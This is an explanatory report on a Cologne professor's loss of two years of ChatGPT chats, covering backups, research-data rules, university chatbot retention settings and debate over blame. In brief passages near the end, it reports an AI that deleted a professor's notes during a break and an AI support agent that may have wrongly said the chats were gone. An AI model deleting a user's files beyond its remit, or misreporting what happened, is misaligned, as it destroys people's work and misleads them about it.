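She has lost a morning's writing and some notes from the past few days. She can open a new chat, upload the latest draft and the list of decisions, and explain what she was doing. ChatGPT's suggestions will take a while to become as useful as they were on Tuesday, but she won't miss the deadline because of it.

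Without the routine, she would have only the originals of her uploaded files and whatever she had e-mailed to colleagues. The cut paragraphs and the list of decisions preserve much of what Bucher called "intellectual scaffolding", but people will be most tempted to skip saving them.

Twenty minutes seems a reasonable amount of time to spend, since it is about 5% of the seven hours a week that the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said they saved.

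If she keeps the folder in a service that synchronises her devices, deleting a file on her laptop may also delete it from her office computer. Krammer recommends local, institutional or version-controlled backups. Version control keeps earlier versions of a file, so she could also recover a good paragraph after pasting a bad rewrite over it.

### What research rules cover

Researchers have formal duties to keep some of their material. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of academic research, set these out in its 2019 code, *Guidelines for Safeguarding Good Research Practice*. Under the code, researchers should document how they reached their results and normally keep the data behind published findings for ten years, at their institution or in a shared repository.

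In the code, "data" chiefly means raw data, which for a plant scientist might be growth measurements, genetic sequences or microscope images. Bucher doesn't seem to have lost any of these. Unfinished grant applications and old lectures aren't the data behind a published finding, so the ten-year rule probably didn't apply to most of his missing chats.

A chat can become part of the research record. If a scientist asks ChatGPT to sort 400 written survey answers into categories and then publishes the totals, nobody can properly check the result without knowing what she asked and what ChatGPT replied. She should keep the prompts, the replies and the name of the model with the survey answers, just as she would keep the protocol for a laboratory experiment.

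The European Commission's *Living Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research*, first published in 2024, come closer to covering prompts. These non-binding guidelines recommend that researchers disclose any substantial use of AI tools and, where relevant, make their prompts and the output available. A researcher whose account has been wiped can't provide either. But the advice is meant to make research open to inspection, and a researcher could follow it and still lose every draft of her next proposal.

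The University of Cologne's *Leitlinie zur Nutzung von KI-Anwendungen in Studium und Lehre* (2026), a guideline on AI in teaching from its arts faculty, also covers good research practice. It requires every member of the university to keep "complete and traceable documentation" of all data collected in research, and treats a breach of these principles as misconduct. The faculty adopted the guideline nine months after Bucher's loss, and he works in a different field, but it also summarises a university-wide AI directive that is binding for teaching.

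That directive mainly covers which tools people use and what they type into them. Cologne keeps a whitelist of approved AI tools. Staff may also teach with free browser-based tools that aren't on the list, as long as they don't enter sensitive data, but the guideline doesn't extend this permission to paid subscriptions such as Plus. Lecturers may enter their own writing, so copyright would not have stopped Bucher from pasting in his own lecture notes.

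Krammer argues that university policies typically require researchers to store "primary research materials" on institutional or other recoverable systems. That rule suits measurements, but it may not cover a half-written proposal or a prompt for shortening an abstract. Researchers should back these up whether or not a policy requires it, because they will want them again.

### University chatbots and managed plans

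Bucher didn't have to use a personal subscription. By March 2025, the University of Cologne was offering all its staff and students a chatbot run by the GWDG, a research computing centre in Göttingen. That chatbot might have been better for confidentiality, but not necessarily for keeping his work.

The GWDG's service, Chat AI, stores conversations only in the user's browser, according to a presentation by Christian Boehme. This has the advantage of leaving no archive on a server, but users may lose all their conversations if they move to a new laptop or clear the browser's stored site data. When Bucher's chats vanished from ChatGPT, one of the first things he did was clear his browser's cache. If he had been using Chat AI and had cleared the site data too, he could have deleted the chats he was trying to find.

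Unlike ChatGPT, Chat AI lets users export a conversation and import it again later. A scientist who saves her exports could therefore continue an old conversation after losing the original.

The University of Cologne also runs AI models on its own high-performance computer, which staff and students reach through a website called KI:connect. The university says researchers may use these models even for confidential reviews of DFG grant applications.

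RWTH Aachen University, in the same state, also uses KI:connect. The system there automatically deletes old, unused chats after a certain time and notifies users beforehand. Users must confirm before deleting a chat themselves, and the university tells them that deleted chats cannot be restored. Cologne may have chosen different settings.

The University of Mainz has a stricter limit, and its chatbot deletes each chat after 30 days unless the user has archived it, in which case it stays permanently, according to the university's *AI Chat* help page. A lecturer who drafts an exam there in early June without archiving the chat will find it gone by mid-July, even though they did not delete it.

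The word "archive" could easily mislead someone who uses both services. Archiving a chat in the Mainz service saves it from deletion, whereas OpenAI states that archiving a chat in ChatGPT doesn't change how long the company keeps it. A professor who knows archiving only as a way to tidy ChatGPT's sidebar could lose a term's work in Mainz by not archiving it.

Humboldt University in Berlin has its own chatbot, which stores neither prompts nor replies, according to the university's *Guidelines for the use of generative AI tools*. This protects privacy, but users have to copy out anything they want to keep.

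The other option is for a university to buy ChatGPT Edu and manage the workspace for its members. A professor on this plan doesn't need to find the training setting, but the university decides how long chats are kept.

| Service | How long a saved chat lasts | How to keep a copy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | Until the user deletes it | Data export |
| ChatGPT Edu | Until the user deletes it or the university's time limit expires | Data export, if the university allows it |
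| KI:connect at Aachen | Until the system deletes it as old and unused | Chat export |
| Mainz chatbot | 30 days, or permanently if archived | Archive it, or copy the text into a document |
| GWDG's Chat AI | As long as the browser keeps its data | Export, with the option to import it again |

OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* says that data export is off until an administrator enables it. It isn't available at all if the workspace has "data residency", which keeps data stored in a particular region. A European university that chooses European storage to protect its staff's privacy therefore also takes away their easiest way to make a backup.

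A managed plan also ties the chats to a job. When someone leaves the workspace, their access ends immediately, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher's contract ends on 30 September and her university keeps chats for 90 days. She gets her chats back if the university rehires her and adds her back to the workspace in early December, but by February they have been deleted. With unlimited retention the chats would survive, but she still couldn't read them unless she returned. KI:connect similarly ties accounts to university membership, and KI:connect.nrw's template privacy notice has a blank for the number of days the data will remain.

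Faculty who leave San José State University in California can use many of its systems for another year, but in June 2026 they had no such grace period for ChatGPT, according to the university's *ChatGPT Usage Eligibility*. The university had no way to warn people before their accounts disappeared, and told them that they could not export anything. OpenAI's current instructions describe an export for Edu workspaces, so the university's advice about exporting may be out of date.

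ChatGPT Edu wouldn't have protected Bucher's chats from a mistaken click either, because OpenAI's usual rules apply when members delete their own chats. A university's IT department could perhaps have pressed OpenAI harder for an explanation than one customer paying €20 a month, but it couldn't have undone the deletion.

Since November 2026 OpenAI has also offered successful applicants three free Plus seats for up to 12 months, one for the researcher and two for collaborators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists biology among the eligible fields. By default, OpenAI does not train on what these researchers type, although it may study how they use ChatGPT. Researchers can build up many irreplaceable drafts in a year, so anyone who accepts the offer should learn in the first week how to export their chats.

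Researchers who want full control can run a smaller model on their own laptop, with a program such as LM Studio or Jan. Cologne is planning a guide to this. No data has to leave the device, and an ordinary backup of the laptop should normally include the chats. However, these models are less capable, and a good one needs an expensive machine.

### Students' exam answers

Bucher also used ChatGPT to analyse his students' answers. This raises a problem that backups don't solve, because the work belongs partly to the students. The press accounts don't show exactly what he uploaded or whether he removed names first.

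The Cologne guideline allows lecturers to enter copyrighted or sensitive material only into whitelisted AI tools. Exam answers fall under this rule because they contain personal data and the students hold the copyright in them. The guideline also bans entering personal data, such as names, contact details and marks, into any AI tool. It isn't obvious how to reconcile these two rules, but entering exam answers into an unapproved chatbot through a personal account would break both.

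Other universities in the state have similar rules. RWTH Aachen University's *Legal information* generally bars users from entering other people's personal data, even into the university's own chatbot. Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, a university of applied sciences near Bonn, gives its members a checklist on which they confirm that they aren't entering such data and that they have the right to use any copyrighted material, including exam papers.

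This doesn't rule out AI in marking altogether. At Cologne's arts faculty, examiners may use it to sort answers or make initial corrections, but they have to decide the marks themselves. A lecturer who wants help with 80 biology answers could use an approved tool and replace the names with numbers first. This would reduce the risk but might not remove it, because a student's answer can reveal who she is, and the lecturer still has the list that matches numbers to names. Removing names also doesn't solve the separate problem of copyright.

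Often the lecturer doesn't need to upload students' answers. He can read them, notice that a third of the class has confused two kinds of root fungus, and ask ChatGPT for a clearer explanation or a better question. That chat contains nothing about any student, so he can keep it for as long as he likes.

He should make as few copies of the exam answers as possible. The originals belong in the university's exam records, where losing a chatbot account can't affect them. If he has pasted them into a personal account, his monthly export will copy them to his own disk along with his grant drafts, and he will have to find and delete them in both places.

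## Who was to blame?

Many people who responded publicly to Bucher's column in January and February 2026 blamed him, though they disagreed about what he had done wrong. Some faulted him for not keeping backups, some for treating a chatbot as an archive, and some for using one at all. Others took his side and blamed the product. Commenters often did not distinguish between these complaints, but Bucher could have been careless with his files and still have been right that the setting was badly designed.

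### Why the mockery became news

The press reported the laughter at the professor as well as his loss. Gizmodo put "World Laughs in His Face" in its headline, and Felton described people as "Less Than Sympathetic" in another. Gizmodo argued that the same story would probably have drawn some sympathy in another era, but that many people now think of AI as a "slop machine". On this view, the jokes were worth reporting because they showed how much some people disliked AI.

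It also mattered that Bucher is a senior scientist who told the story under his own name in one of the world's best-known journals. In a thread about the column on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter passes on a remark from someone who would never have admitted to such a thing: "you wouldn't be able to torture it out of me".

Many of the jokes came from the social network Bluesky. "Amazing sob story: 'ChatGPT deleted all the work I hadn't done'," one user wrote. Another suggested that Bucher might not have written the column himself. Tangermann reports that angrier users called on the university to fire Bucher.

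These posts show that some people held such views and that reporters could easily find them, but not how common the views were. Gizmodo supports the word "World" with a handful of posts, and Felton quotes one of the same posts, which calls ChatGPT a "climate-killing, suicide-encouraging plagiarism machine". Reporters tend to pick posts that are funny or furious. Readers who winced at the column and exported their own chats probably posted nothing.

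Krammer wrote a month later that the column attracted "widespread sympathy". He gives no more evidence for this than Gizmodo gives for its claim that the world laughed. PC Gamer was sympathetic, at least at first, and invited readers who had ever deleted a work file to "pour one out" with its writer. The discussions on Hacker News and Slashdot were split. Only a survey could show what academics in general thought, and none of the press accounts mentions one.

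### Should he have kept backups?

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, makes the simplest case against Bucher, pleading with readers to always back up their data on a different machine. Bucher had written that he assumed basic protections would be in place, and Downes answers, "Never assume." Belshaw finds it "cavalier" to have no backups when your livelihood depends on your output. One Hacker News commenter quotes a German saying, "Kein Backup, kein Mitleid" (no backup, no sympathy), but has never had the heart to say it to a friend with a dead computer.

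This advice is hard to fault. Sigmalive's *Καθηγητής βγήκε για διάλειμμα και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη του διέγραψε τις σημειώσεις* (2026), a Cypriot news story from November, describes a professor whose AI deleted his notes while he took a break. He restored all the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, and published his experience as a warning. If Bucher had kept full copies of his chats, he would have lost only an afternoon or so.

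A missing backup makes a deletion more damaging but doesn't cause it. If a landlord's faulty pipe floods a flat, an uninsured tenant loses more than an insured one, but the landlord is still responsible for the pipe. Bucher had also saved partial copies, so the commenters who accused him of never making a backup in two years were wrong.

Downes's standard is also stricter than most people's habits. A Hacker News commenter asks how many readers regularly back up their Google Docs, and admits to having exported their own data only a few times over the years because Google never seems to lose anything. Bucher's assumption is understandable but unsafe, because a big company can protect files very well against a broken disk and still delete them when a customer presses the wrong button.

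Bucher is partly responsible for how much he lost, but that doesn't excuse ChatGPT's design if the app deleted his work without warning.

### Did ChatGPT invite him to rely on it?

Krammer goes further than Downes and clears the company completely. "OpenAI did nothing wrong," he writes, because the system worked "precisely as documented and agreed to by the user prior to use". This could be true if Bucher pressed "Delete all", but not if the training switch erased his chats, because according to OpenAI's help pages the switch doesn't delete them.

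Krammer also concedes that clearer warnings "would certainly have helped" and that the case points to a "genuine design gap". If the design had such a gap, it is hard to see how OpenAI did nothing wrong. Perhaps he means only that the company broke no promise, which is a weaker but more plausible claim.

His main complaint is that Bucher used a chatbot to store work. One Slashdot commenter defends a similar view by comparing ChatGPT to Google's search engine, arguing that a careful researcher who needed a record of searches would keep it somewhere else and should do the same with chats. Another commenter replies that ChatGPT sorts chats into project folders so that people can go on working in them, which Google doesn't do with searches. Google Drive is a better comparison, and people expect their files to stay there.

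On Hacker News, one commenter likened Bucher to a person who stores files in the Windows Recycle Bin. Another replied that, unlike the bin, ChatGPT history is a place where people are supposed to keep things. The second commenter has the stronger argument. ChatGPT keeps chats until the user deletes them and lets users put them in named folders, which gives people a fairly clear reason to expect that they can come back to their work.

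In a LinkedIn post reported in Chinese by unwire.hk (2026), Manal Iskander blames the loss on a gap between the product and what people expect of it, not on user error. She argues that ChatGPT is an interface with a memory, not a storage system, but that using it subtly encourages people to treat it as cloud storage and a place to run their projects. The same article cites a Reuters figure of 400 million weekly users by February 2025. With that many users, OpenAI could be sure that some would have no copies of their work and that some would press the wrong button.

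The subscription fee strengthens Bucher's case less than he seems to think. Someone who pays €20 a month can reasonably expect a service that works as described, but OpenAI didn't list backups among the benefits. Even if users are right to expect ChatGPT to keep their work, they have no good reason to keep the only copy there.

One Slashdot commenter, who works at an American research university, thinks Bucher had less excuse than an ordinary customer because he had a grants office, several kinds of storage and a university centre for research data that offers training and consultations. Another commenter, who has spent 14 years at an American university, has never met anyone there who provides such help. Cologne does seem to offer more support than that commenter describes, but a researcher won't think to ask for it until he realises that his chats are worth protecting.

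### Was it reckless to try the setting?

The top reply on Slashdot treats the loss as a successful experiment, since Bucher wanted to know what would happen and found out. Another commenter brings up the safety test at Chernobyl. A third asks why he didn't spend $20 on a second account and test the setting there.

Testing the training switch on a new account first might not have prevented the loss, because a new account has no history to delete. Bucher could have turned the switch off, found that everything still worked, and concluded that it was safe to do the same on his main account. The test would have revealed the danger only if he had first added chats and projects to the new account, and he would have done that only if he already suspected that the switch might delete them.

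He had little reason to suspect that changing the setting would erase his work. People change settings to see what they do, and they expect to be able to change them back. One of his defenders on Slashdot points out that refusing to share data ought to affect only what happens from then on. Most software doesn't erase old work when someone changes a preference. Exporting his chats first would have been wise, but it wasn't reckless to skip this when the setting looked ordinary.

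If he actually pressed "Delete all", the experiment wasn't the problem, because he could have made the same mistake while looking for any other control on that page.

### Should he have done the work himself?

The harshest critics hardly cared about the settings. Angela Collier, a physicist who makes popular science videos, was appalled that a professor would use ChatGPT for his teaching and grant writing. Felton quotes her asking, "How did you get a PhD if you need help writing an email?" Her video about the column is called "this is what 2 years of chatgpt does to your brain". ODU's *For your consideration* (2024, updated April 2026), a lecturer's page of recommended videos, includes it above a line, apparently Collier's, saying that daily chatbot use "destroys your brain".

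Bucher's column can't show that ChatGPT harmed his judgement. It describes one man who kept too few copies of his work, as people did long before chatbots existed. Collier would need to know what Bucher's judgement was like before he used ChatGPT, or to compare heavy users with similar people who don't use it.

The complaint about his working methods is more serious. Students may reasonably object if a chatbot wrote their exam, and several Hacker News commenters called this a fraud on them. But the passages quoted in the press don't show how much Bucher left to ChatGPT. If he used it to "structure" a grant application or "revise" a paper, he probably supplied the substance himself, but "create exams" could mean almost anything. One commenter suggests that the chatbot may have only assisted him, as a calculator does. If he put students' answers into a personal account, that would be a problem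 no matter how much of the other work he did himself.

None of this has much to do with the deletion. Bucher would have the same complaint if he had typed every word himself into an online notebook and a privacy setting had wiped it, and even if he had backed up all his chats, Collier would still think he should write his own e-mails. A Hacker News commenter who describes himself as "pretty anti-AI" says the case "isn't really anything to do with AI", because any online service could have the same trap. Another agrees with Collier about Bucher's working habits but finds her a little too harsh about the data loss.

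Objections to AI could affect how much sympathy the professor deserves for the loss. If ChatGPT wrote most of the text, it could write most of it again. Some commenters also point out that he still has the finished documents. Both points are fair, but they apply less to his unfinished work and discarded drafts.

Bucher answered this criticism by saying that universities are pushing people towards these tools: "We are increasingly being encouraged to integrate generative AI into research and teaching." Gizmodo thinks he has a point, and VICE, which otherwise makes fun of him, also complains that universities push staff to use unproven AI tools. This is a good reply to people who want him fired for using AI, but a much weaker defence of how he stored his work, because nobody seems to have encouraged him to keep it in a personal account, and Cologne had offered its own chatbot since March 2025.

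Still, a university that wants its staff to use AI should explain how to keep what they make with it. An employee of another German academic institution, commenting on Hacker News, says that administrations there are still deciding whether and how to regulate AI while some professors already rely on it heavily. He finds the story "completely believable" but thinks Bucher was strangely naive.

### Does he deserve credit for telling the story?

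Roland Gromes, a teaching coordinator at Heidelberg University, gave Bucher "kudos" for sharing "a deeply flawed workflow and a stupid mistake". He added that many academics think they can see the pitfalls, but anyone can be naive. Even the Slashdot commenter who brought up Chernobyl thought Bucher was right to publish, because it would warn at least some people.

Gromes is right about this. Bucher gained very little from the column, and readers who exported their chats because of it are better off. If admitting a mistake brings calls for dismissal, the next professor who loses his work will probably keep quiet about it.

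The column would have been a better warning if Bucher had identified the control he used and accepted more responsibility. Belshaw, who once wiped his own phone by accident, notes that he didn't write an article "blaming everyone except myself". This is a bit unfair to Bucher, who admits he assumed that protections existed. But in the extracts the press published, he never says he should have kept full copies.

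### How the blame depends on the cause

Bucher is partly to blame for not keeping full copies, whatever erased the chats. The rest of the blame depends on what erased them, which nobody has established.

| What happened | Bucher's part | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|
| He clicked through a clear prompt to delete everything | He confirmed the deletion | It offered no way to reverse a mistake |
| He pressed "Delete all" and no prompt appeared | He pressed the wrong button | It let one click destroy two years of chats |
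| The training switch or another fault erased the chats | None in the deletion itself | It caused the deletion and failed to explain it |
| He pressed "Archive all" | He hid the chats by accident | Its support staff wrongly told him they were gone |

Krammer's verdict is most nearly right in the first case, and Bucher's complaint is strongest in the third. People who were certain of either view were mostly assuming they knew what caused the loss.

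### Was it an AI failure?

The OECD's monitor lists the loss as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that using ChatGPT, an AI system, "directly led" to the permanent loss of valuable work, and that ChatGPT's design provided no warning or way to recover it. The entry classes the harm as actual, not just possible, and calls the AI system's role "pivotal". It files the case under privacy and transparency, and lists those affected as workers and consumers.

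The website warns readers not to report this AI-generated text as the official view of the OECD or its members. The text also presents Bucher's disputed account as fact.

A bigger objection is that the chats disappeared from the account software around the language model, and the model itself didn't do anything. Bucher doesn't report that it gave him a false answer or ran a command that deleted his folders. If a photo website erased someone's albums, few people would call it an AI incident just because the site also used AI to recognise faces.

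Unlike Bucher, the professor in Sigmalive's story lost files because the AI itself deleted them. A Slashdot commenter confused Bucher's loss with a case of this kind. He thought he remembered it from months earlier and believed the user had told the chatbot not to change anything in his folders, but Bucher's account includes no such instruction.

The OECD's label has some merit, though. People buy ChatGPT as a single product, and the model uses saved chats and project files when it replies. The setting that Bucher says he changed probably exists only because OpenAI trains its models on customers' conversations. A regulator who wants to know how AI companies treat their customers would have good reason to include the case.

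OpenAI's AI support agent may also have failed him afterwards. If the chats were in his archive the whole time, the agent should have suggested looking there, though the human employee didn't suggest it either.

The available evidence fits the description "a data loss in an AI product" better than "an AI failure", so this incident should not count towards estimates of how often AI models cause harm.

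### Later statements

Bucher, the University of Cologne and OpenAI appear to have made no further public statements about the loss as of early December 2026. OpenAI's last known comment, given to *Nature* in January and reproduced by Windows Central, doesn't explain what erased the chats.
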